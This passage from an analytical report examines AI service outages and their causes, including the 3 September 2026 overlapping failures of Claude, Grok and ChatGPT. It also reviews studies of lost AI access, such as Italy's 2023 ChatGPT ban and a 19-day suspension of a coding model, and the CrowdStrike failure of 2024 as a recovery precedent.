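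Overload spread in a similar way through ChatGPT on 19 July 2026, although the trouble began in a database. OpenAI (2026) explains that cloud maintenance disabled one regional copy of a database used by an internal identity service, and the remaining copies in the region couldn't handle all the work. Database requests slowed or failed, which reduced the effectiveness of caches that store recent results to avoid repeated lookups. This put more load on other services, until protective controls began rejecting requests. Engineers started moving traffic to other regions by hand after 38 minutes, and service was back to normal 19 minutes later.

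When operators deliberately reject requests, they call it load shedding. It keeps the queue short, so the requests they accept are answered in time. In the example, a fleet that sheds load well can still answer 50 of every 80 requests at close to normal speed, and the operator can decide which 50, perhaps by favouring hospitals or the customers who pay most. Operators can also give some users a smaller model. If that model needs a third as much computing per answer, moving 45 of the 80 requests to it would let the working chips answer all 80.

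These controls can also fail. On 2 June 2026, a fault in shared infrastructure disrupted the system that enforces usage limits for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI, the system then rejected requests as if users had exceeded their limits. Customers paying for priority processing also waited longer, because the delay occurred before their requests reached a model.

### Moving research chips to serving

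Whether a loss of chips causes a shortage depends on how busy the chips were. If a fleet was using a share *u* of its capacity and loses a share *L* of its chips, the share of requests it can't serve is

1 − (1 − *L*)/*u*,

or zero if the result is negative. The table applies the formula to fleets that are more or less busy.

| Capacity in use before the fault | Unserved after losing 25% of chips | After losing 50% | After losing 75% |
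|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 17% | 58% |
| 80% | 6% | 37.5% | 69% |
| 95% | 21% | 47% | 74% |

Demand rises and falls over the day, so the same fleet could be in the top row at night and in the bottom row by mid-afternoon.

The leading AI companies can also use their research chips as a reserve. Suppose a company divides its computing about evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025, with 100 units for research and 100 for serving users, who normally need 80. If a fault disables half of each, 50 units remain for serving. The company can still meet the whole demand by moving over 30 of its 50 surviving research units, which leaves 20 for research, a fifth of the normal amount. The serving chips would then have no spare capacity, and returning them to 80 percent use would take all 50 research units.

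If the five leading laboratories had about 3 million H100-equivalents serving users and 3 million doing research at the end of 2025, the reference case would leave them 900,000 short for serving, with 1.5 million research chips still working. In theory, the laboratories could still answer every request by moving research chips to serving. A company that only runs models built by others has no research chips to move.

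Switching chips takes time, and some can't switch at all. Engineers have to copy the model onto the chips being switched, and thousands of servers may need to read it from the same storage at once. If the fault has disabled chips at random, engineers also have to assemble groups from the chips that still work, as in training.

The chips may also be the wrong kind. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and each has its own software problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September of that year. According to InfoQ (2025), one came from misconfigured TPU servers and corrupted some outputs, and another was a fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The third was a routing error that affected 16 percent of requests to one model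 in its worst hour. These bugs got through during normal operation, so a company moving its models to unfamiliar chips in an emergency could easily introduce more.

Some sites are hard to combine. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its other sites because of communication delays and mismatched chips. These problems hinder training more than inference, since separate sites can answer separate requests. But to serve users from a former research site, operators still need enough network capacity between it and the systems that hold users' accounts and conversations. Contracts or rules about where customer data may go could also prevent operators from using a site.

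Reassigning chips between models can itself cause an outage. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI's automated systems were doing this when a protective control paused part of the process. The systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. According to OpenAI, when the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took multiple inference engines, the systems that run the models, out of service together. Errors in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, rose for about half an hour. After a mass throttling, a company would have to make many such changes quickly.

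Running both kinds of work under the same control system should make switching faster, but it also lets faults spread. OpenAI explains in *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) that a control system meant mainly for low-priority work was also managing some live inference. A faulty code change to that system degraded one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT Search for about 35.

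Owners of governed accelerators might be unable to switch them from training to answering requests. If a chip's licence covered only training, the owner would need a new licence first, and the body that issues licences might be the source of the problem. Switching ordinary chips might take minutes where one scheduler already handles both training and requests, or days where engineers have to adapt the software or the network, but these times are guesses.

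### Outages with and without lost chips

The best-documented loss of accelerators from a running AI service began at 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June 2025. OpenAI traced it to a routine daily update of the operating system on its GPU servers. The update restarted a program that manages network connections, and that program conflicted with another networking program on the same machines. The affected servers lost all their network routes, so nothing could reach their GPUs, which were still working.

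Engineers received alerts immediately. For the first two hours they rebalanced the remaining capacity, and the error rate was only about 5 percent at 1:45 am. The worst period ran from 2 am to 8 am, when up to 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed. It began mid-morning in Europe, so rising demand may have contributed. Engineers had to reinstall system software to repair the servers, and they had no emergency tool for restoring the network connections quickly. The major API models were all working by 9:40 am, but full recovery took until 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the update.

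OpenAI doesn't give the share of servers it lost, but we can estimate it roughly from the error rate. If the fleet had been running at 80 percent of capacity and no failed requests were retried, a 35 percent error rate would mean that 48 percent of the chips were missing. If every failed request was retried once, the loss would be about 30 percent. The real figure could lie outside this range, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how busy the fleet was. Still, one bad update may have briefly taken out a share of a leading AI company's serving chips not far below the half in the reference case.

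ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, took the length of the outage as a sign of changes in the underlying systems, because simple overload usually ends within hours, once traffic falls or operators add capacity. Two weeks later, OpenAI had a much shorter outage. According to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), an incorrect routing rule sent requests to the wrong service, and most requests to a widely used part of the API failed. Engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes. A larger share of requests to that part of the API failed than in the earlier outage, but all the chips were ready to work as soon as the rule was gone.

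Duration is not a reliable test, though, as four outages in July 2026 show. On 14 July, a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI fixed this by reversing the change. The database failure came on 19 July. On 23 July, a cloud provider's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI moved traffic elsewhere, but the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then began dropping traffic in other regions and caused a second wave of errors.

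The outage of 25 July began when OpenAI released a configuration that was incompatible with an internal service. Users couldn't log in or load their data, but OpenAI lost no capacity. Engineers reversed the change within an hour. Then a bug in the deployment system let automated software reinstall the bad configuration, and the service failed again. If a faulty rule for governed accelerators were reinstalled in the same way, chips that engineers had just repaired would stop again.

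| Date | What failed | Duration | Accelerators lost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 June 2025 | Operating system update on GPU servers | 15 h 24 min | Many unreachable |
| 24 June 2025 | Routing rule | 13 min | None |
| 4 March 2026 | Reassignment of chips between models | 30 min | Some, briefly |
| 14 July 2026 | Traffic configuration | 40 min | None |
| 19 July 2026 | Regional database | 57 min | None |
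| 23 July 2026 | Cloud provider's network | 6 h 42 min | One region hard to reach |
| 25 July 2026 | Configuration of an internal service | 85 min, in two parts | None |

A bad rule can also stop healthy machines from doing legitimate work, as happened in general cloud computing in June 2025, when Google Cloud distributed an update to its usage quotas that contained blank fields. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, recounts that the update spread worldwide within seconds and triggered a software defect, and many of Google's services returned errors for about three hours. Some services at another company, Cloudflare, also failed because one of its systems relied on storage that stopped working during the Google outage.

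### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok, and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of each other. Published start times differ by a few minutes because some mark the first errors and others the first public notice. The times below are converted to UTC and come mainly from WIRED and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

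| Service | Errors began | Resolved | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 13:30 | about 17:05 | An outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | 16:55, with a fix in place by 15:17 | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes, measured from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. OpenAI had a fix in place after 34 minutes, so all three were probably failing badly at the same time for a much shorter period.

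Early speculation centred on a shared cloud or network provider. Some reports blamed Microsoft's Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* notes that Azure's incident history had no entry for that region on that day. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

SpaceXAI gave the most specific explanation. In a post that Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reproduces, it blamed its Memphis compute centre and apologised to "our impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic was a likely one, since it was renting all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates at about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also shared a larger site nearby with SpaceXAI and Cursor, which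 makes a coding tool. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that site at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August. Two rival chatbots therefore depended on the same owner's data centres in the same city, which few of their users would have known.

More details emerged the following week. 杨's Chinese article *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, based partly on reporting by The Information, attributes the Memphis outage to construction work that accidentally disrupted a power line. It names Anthropic and Google among the customers affected. It also reports that SpaceXAI's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large operators install, so one broken component could stop a whole cluster. Managers have since begun adding backup power and cooling, although this could slow expansion.

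The Memphis outage probably caused at least part of Claude's trouble. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, Anthropic rented chips in Memphis, and the later report lists it as an affected customer. Users also received errors saying that Claude's servers were overloaded, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), but that summary was automatically generated, and other faults can produce the same message. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and did not name an outside supplier. It had identified the cause by 13:41, according to its status updates, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, perhaps because Anthropic could move work to chips from its other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

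If Memphis was the cause, nearly three hours of problems with Claude is a surprisingly large disruption. If the rest of Anthropic's capacity had stayed at its December 2025 level, Colossus 1 would have made up about 19 percent of the total. A fleet running at 80 percent of capacity could in principle lose that much without refusing any requests. Anthropic may have been running closer to its limit, or relying heavily on Colossus 2 as well. Or the remaining chips may not have been able to run the models from Memphis. The last explanation would fit the list of models in the main incident, which included several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but not Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had a separate, shorter failure that day.

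ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to Memphis. ITPro reports a theory among users of X that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT and Claude were both down. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests then pushed Perplexity, an AI search service, over capacity. Tauschek also warns that software that switches providers automatically can overload whichever one is still working.

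The theory doesn't fit the timing very well. ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's, although users can switch in seconds. More importantly, OpenAI had a fix working by 15:17, while Claude and Grok were still failing and any displaced users would still have been there. ChatGPT is also much larger. Complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report outages, peaked above 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States, compared with roughly 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Complaints are a poor measure of usage, but the gap suggests that Claude and Grok had relatively few users to send. Extra traffic could have made a routing error worse, since the 14 July outage began with too much traffic reaching too few machines, but it is unlikely to have been the whole cause.

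Some reports listed Google's Gemini as a fourth failure, but Google never confirmed one and its status page showed no incident. Notebookcheck counted around 500 Downdetector complaints about Gemini. Tauschek cites a rise in failed requests to Gemini's API between about 14:45 and 15:15, almost exactly when ChatGPT was at its worst and more than an hour after the Memphis outage began. So if Gemini did have problems, people switching from ChatGPT are a better explanation than the power loss in Memphis, even though Google rented chips there.

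Outages at different companies can also overlap by chance. ChatGPT and Claude both had trouble on 20 April 2026 (Moorhouse, 2026, *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage*). OpenAI alone logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, so some were bound to coincide with another company's.

### Uptime records and longer stoppages

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the percentage of time their services have been available over the past 90 days. On 4 September 2026, Notebookcheck found 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. OpenAI's API had 99.94 percent, or a little over an hour of downtime, and Anthropic's had 99.5 percent, or nearly 11 hours. These figures are averages across many models and types of customer, so they can hide outages. OpenAI's page showed 100 percent for Codex the day after an outage that had affected four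 of its components.

Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that rapid swings in data centres' power demand are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Using several data centres can make a service more reliable than any one of them, but that doesn't help if one update stops chips at all of them.

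In the one-hour version of the reference case, if 37.5 percent of requests failed, the loss would equal about 22 minutes of complete downtime, which is less than ChatGPT's weekly average. Three days of failures at this rate would equal 27 hours of complete downtime, about twice what Claude's website had in the whole 90 days. Thirty days would equal 270 hours, which ChatGPT would take eight and a half years to accumulate at its recent rate. These figures assume that nobody reassigns research chips to handle requests.

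Scattered outages totalling 270 hours would do different damage from a month with half the chips missing. Someone who loses a chatbot for three hours can do the work that afternoon or use a competitor. On 3 September, most of the industry's chips were still running. The two Memphis sites together held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, only 3 or 4 percent of the fleet likely to be running by the end of 2026. In the reference case, every competitor would be short of chips too, so customers who switched would lengthen the queue elsewhere. The shortage would also last too long for people to keep putting off their work.

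A longer stoppage would also give companies time to adapt. Over thirty days they could use research clusters to serve customers, shift users to smaller models, raise prices and decide which customers to serve first, so the error rate might be highest on the first morning. In the June 2025 outage, OpenAI's engineers repaired servers because repairs would take only hours. If they had not expected to be able to repair them, they would have had good reason to start moving chips out of research instead.

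Repair time is the hardest thing to infer from past outages, because in nearly all of them the hardware still worked and engineers could undo the mistake themselves. If the fault were in signed firmware or in a chip's built-in rules, they might have to wait for someone else to approve a correction. Restarting so much equipment could then cause further delays. Tauschek recalls that when Amazon accidentally shut down too much of its S3 storage service in 2017, recovery took over four hours because the company hadn't fully restarted some of the systems in years. In October 2025, a fault in an Amazon database spread to other services, and backlogs prolonged the disruption after the database was working again.

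## Natural experiments on people who lost access to AI

Outage records show how many requests failed, but not how much work went undone. To measure the lost work, economists look for natural experiments, events that change conditions for some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, the United States government suspended a leading coding model for 19 days in 2026, and ordinary outages have repeatedly cut people off for a few hours.

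### The difference-in-differences method

Simply comparing people's output before and after they lose access can mislead. Italy's ban, for example, began a week before Easter, when many people work less anyway. The difference-in-differences method corrects for this by subtracting the change in a comparison group that kept its access. The figures below are invented.

| Average changes to code per week | Before the ban | During the ban | Difference |
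|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in Italy | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Developers in a neighbouring country | 80 | 76 | −4 |

The estimated effect of the ban is −12 − (−4) = −8 changes a week. Without the ban, the Italians would have made about 96 changes a week, so it cut their output by a little over 8 percent.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the weeks before the ban. They also run placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with a false start date for the ban and should show no effect.

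### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses because Italy's data protection authority had found that ChatGPT violated privacy law. Access returned on 28 April. The ban was a good natural experiment because it was unrelated to how productive Italians were and almost nobody expected it. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that no press article had warned of it.

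Three studies have used the ban to measure programmers' output, with conflicting results. All three use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps a public, timestamped record of work on open projects.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared professional users in Italy with others in Austria and France, over 8,000 people in all. It found that output in Italy fell by about 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. Output here means only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can install, and the result covers only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 24 in every 1,000 of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that by about 12.

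Because releases are so rare, the estimate is also very imprecise. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 9 to 91 percent. Broader measures of output showed no statistically significant change, meaning that any change could be due to chance. Users without an organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

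Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers might have lost time finding ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the ban began, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban began with four after. They found no significant effect on output overall. But users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Users who had joined earlier produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (logged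 bugs and requests). Their chance of closing one on a given day, normally about 2 percent, fell by 0.8 percentage points, although the evidence for this is weaker.

The result changed mainly because the new version uses a different measure, which is whether a user did any productive work on a given day, such as submitting code. Users did so on about 23 percent of days, roughly ten times as often as they published a release. The new sample was also larger and no longer limited to professionals, and the analysis separated newer users from long-standing ones. The two versions contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, since the first also found no significant fall in broad measures of output. In the first version, the drop in releases came mainly from users who joined before 2016, which fits the later finding that experienced programmers were hurt more by losing access.

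Kreitmeir and Raschky think losing ChatGPT helped beginners because it often gave wrong answers in 2023 and beginners were worse at noticing them. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction. Either way, the finding is weak evidence about the effects of losing today's far more capable models.

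The third study found the opposite for beginners. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, submitted code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the ban (95 percent interval roughly 2 to 10 percent). It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced users showed no significant change. The newest users may still have been about 8 percent below normal in the month after ChatGPT came back. Italian users also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though that estimate is less certain.

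| Study | People | Comparison countries | Time studied after the ban began | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two business days, then three more | Releases down about 50% for two days, in one group |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days | None overall, a rise among newer users |
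| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks, and four after the ban | Down 6.4%, and 15.2% among the newest users |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days was too short to show the real effect, but their own weekly figures don't support this very well. Their estimate for the first week of the ban, which contains the same four working days, is already a fall of 8 percent. The teams also chose different countries, definitions of a beginner, and measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky tried counting activities too and got results broadly similar to their original ones, so the difference in measurement may not explain the conflict, which remains unresolved.

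*Beyond Code* is the more useful of the two for a thirty-day stoppage because it covers the whole ban. Its weekly estimates are falls of about 8, 3, 1 and 7 percent. Only the first is clearly different from zero, and there is no sign that the harm grew steadily.

All these estimates probably understate what people lose without AI, since some Italians still had it. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available, but this seems to be a mistake, since Bonabi and colleagues report that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. The realistic substitute was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types. To test whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell by 5 percent in the supported languages and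 8.5 percent in the others, too small a gap to show much switching.

### Financial analysts during the ban

Company networks often block VPNs, so office workers may have found the ban harder to avoid than independent programmers did. Financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, are a good test because several in different countries follow the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firm. Bad news about the firm would affect both groups, but only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT.

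Italian analysts became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast and issued forecasts 29 percent less often, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that accuracy also fell. Software that detects AI-written text showed that analysts in Italy used AI less, which is evidence that the ban worked. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing.

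The ban also widened the bid-ask spread on Italian shares, which is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. A wider spread makes trading more expensive and is often a sign that some traders know more than others. The spread widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT.

In the 2023 working paper, Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily help with lost around 9 percent of their value relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This is a poor measure of what a month without ChatGPT costs, because share prices reflect expectations about many future years. These companies' shares also did not noticeably recover in the two months after access returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have feared further regulation. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

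### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages offer many small natural experiments. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used them to test whether investors relied on ChatGPT. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Lee reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, when investors have the most to read, and for companies whose shareholders included many institutions that trade often.

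Cheng and colleagues also found that during outages, trades moved prices less and prices varied less. They interpret this as a fall in informed trading, because trades based on new information tend to move prices more. They also found that over longer periods, trading with AI's help made share prices reflect companies' prospects better.

A later study of small investors, Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), found a similar drop in volume but reached a much less favorable conclusion about AI. It covers 2,340 stocks during 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, and compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' number of trades fell by 6.3 percent and their trading volume by 5.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval for volume of about 1 to 10 percent implied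 by the reported statistics.

Share prices were 9 percent less volatile during these outages, and bid-ask spreads narrowed slightly, whereas in Italy they had widened. The study's explanation is that ChatGPT leads many small investors to the same conclusion at once, so they overreact together. If so, markets worked slightly better during the outages.

The fall in trading persisted after days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, so it is unlikely to be explained by big news sending so many people to ChatGPT that it fails. The data don't identify which investors used ChatGPT, but other evidence suggests that many did. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of the news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages.

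These results show that people used ChatGPT and didn't fully replace it within a few hours, but they don't measure economic damage. An investor who can't get a summary of a company's accounts at 11 am may buy the same shares at 2 pm, and some of the trades that never happened may have been bad ones.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

All the evidence above comes from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly asked a chatbot questions and copied the answers. Since then, many programmers have started giving whole tasks to coding agents, which write, test and revise code on their own. Two studies from November 2026 cover this later period.

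In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure companies and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger on which people run financial programs. Some of these programs are trading bots that profit from small price differences between exchanges. Ethereum records each new bot's release and every trade it makes, so Wu could check whether outages affected the writing of software, its operation or both.

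On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of normal. It was 82 percent the next day and 66 percent the day after, then rose to 123 percent three days after the outage. Wu attributes the rebound to an outage delaying programs at different stages of preparation, many of which then appear together. Taken at face value, the shortfall over the first three days was about 85 percent of a normal day's releases, and the rebound made up 23 percent, or a little over a quarter of the loss. However, the rebound is too uncertain to rule out chance, and more of the delayed work may have appeared later.

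Bots that were already running traded as usual. During outages anywhere in the industry, one common type of trade continued at 99 percent of its normal rate. These bots have to act within milliseconds, too quickly to consult a large AI model, so they don't need one once they are written. The same operators also released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

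Wu's estimates have several weaknesses. Nobody can see which operators use AI. The eight-hour figure comes from a statistical model that assumes each hour of an outage has the same effect, but the outages in the register that affected developers lasted 3.6 hours on average. The effects were also smaller on Base, a second network. One type of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, was well below normal during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

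The other study is about the loss of a whole model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive suspended every customer's access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8 within a day. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test made of real software problems, Fable 5 had solved 80 percent and Opus 4.8 had solved 69 percent.

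The switch made little difference. Hua found that the share of proposed changes that became part of a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Each developer proposed 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua suggests that the older model could already do most of the tasks people give to agents.

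This measure could easily miss a real loss. Over 90 percent of proposed changes already succeeded, and the developers themselves had approved 95 percent of the changes in a sample that Hua checked. A worse model might have produced worse code, or taken up an extra hour of its user's time, without affecting the result. Fable 5 had also been available to the developers for only three days, so they had little time to build their work around it.

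Still, Hua's result suggests that many programmers might get nearly as much done in a mass throttling if companies moved them to a slightly weaker model to save computing. But the developers who lost Fable 5 switched to another very strong model that had enough chips to run it. A model small enough to make up for the loss of half the world's AI chips might be a much larger drop in capability.

### If everyone lost capacity at once

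Lee's article quotes Cheng as saying that fears that one AI tool's outage would shut down the market are "unwarranted because competing tools are available." That is reasonable when one company fails, but not in the reference case, where its competitors are short of chips too. VPNs got Italians past a legal barrier to servers that were working normally, but in a mass throttling a VPN would only connect users to another overloaded data centre.

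The share of people who depend on AI matters as well. Difference-in-differences gives an average for everyone in the affected group, including those who never used AI and those who got round the ban. If we assume that non-users lose nothing, then

measured fall = share who relied on AI × share of those who really lost it × fall in their output.

The small average fall in output that *Beyond Code* reports for 2023 could be compatible with a large loss today. Suppose 40 percent of Italian developers relied on ChatGPT and half of them found a way round the ban. Both figures are guesses, but they would mean that the 6.4 percent average fall came from the 20 percent of developers who lost access, and that their output fell by 32 percent. If every developer relied on AI to the same degree and had no way round the loss, average output would fall by the full 32 percent.

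On the other hand, people may keep some of what AI has taught them. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. The staff kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned better ways of working. A programmer whose agent does the whole task seems less likely to keep such gains.

Most of these studies also rely on a comparison group that still had AI, and that group may have reduced the harm. When Italian analysts published fewer forecasts, investors could still read those of foreign analysts. Italian programmers could still download code that colleagues in France had written with ChatGPT's help. A worldwide shortage would affect both groups, and a difference-in-differences estimate would subtract out the loss they shared.

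Postponement depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts. The trading studies are the closest match for a one-hour shortage, and they suggest a small dip in activity, some of which people may make up later the same day. Wu's results suggest that a three-day shortage could affect software releases even after the chips return. The Italian ban lasted almost as long as the thirty-day case, and the largest credible estimate for programmers as a whole is a fall of about 10 percent. But the ban came four months after ChatGPT's release, when programmers who lost it could go back to how they had worked the previous autumn.

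## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a precedent

A mass throttling would cut off AI services and require a huge repair effort. The best record of such a repair comes from ordinary computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines in airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days.

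### The update and the repair

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack, and small files sent over the internet regularly update the patterns it looks for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file of 19 July required Falcon to check a 21st piece of information about certain Windows activity, but the program on each machine supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. The mismatch dated from February but had caused no trouble because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position. Part of Falcon loads early in startup, so a machine could crash again every time it restarted.

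The file contained configuration data, not program code. In that respect it was more like a new rule for governed accelerators than new firmware.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and only Windows machines online during that time could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

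Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that kept crashing. A technician typically had to start each one in safe mode, which loads only essential software, then delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might also need a recovery key.

At ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, most of the crashed devices recovered without hands-on repair, although some accounts say that every machine hit by the failure needed it. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,647 crashes among the group's roughly 14,500 devices. Most of the workstations recovered after a restart, presumably because they downloaded the corrected file before they could crash again. ECU Health recovered most of its devices within 24 hours. Only 729 needed hands-on repair, or about one for every 12 crashes. At the same rate, technicians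 worldwide would have had to visit about 700,000 machines.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the faulty update, over 97 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online, and by 29 July about 99 percent were. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that were working again. The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so 99 percent is hard to distinguish from a full recovery.

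### Disrupted hospitals

The most detailed measurements of the disruption come from American hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. It scanned hospitals from the internet in two ways:

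- Every three hours, a program tried to contact each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many answered. The researchers recorded an outage when the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, a measure of normal variation.
- Every two and a half hours, another program contacted the interfaces through which hospitals share electronic health records with outside software. An outage lasted from the first failed attempt until the interface answered again.

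The study covered 2,232 hospitals that use Epic's records software and found disruptions at 759 of them, or 34 percent. The address scans alone detected 460, the interface scans alone detected 206, and both methods detected the other 93. The interface scans found 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before the failure.

Most hospitals recovered the same day. In the address scans, 58.1 percent were back to normal within six hours and 7.8 percent had outages of more than 48 hours. The paper describes these as percentages of services, but the counts of 321 and 43 fit the 553 hospitals that the scans detected. The record interfaces that failed belonged to 52 organisations with 299 hospitals and were down for a median of 5.1 hours. All these durations are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

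Tully and colleagues then visited the web addresses of 1,098 services that had stopped responding, and examined the code of their pages. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for monitoring fetuses, viewing scans and reading patients' records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The remaining services, more than half of the total, were irrelevant to patients, like donation pages, or impossible to identify.

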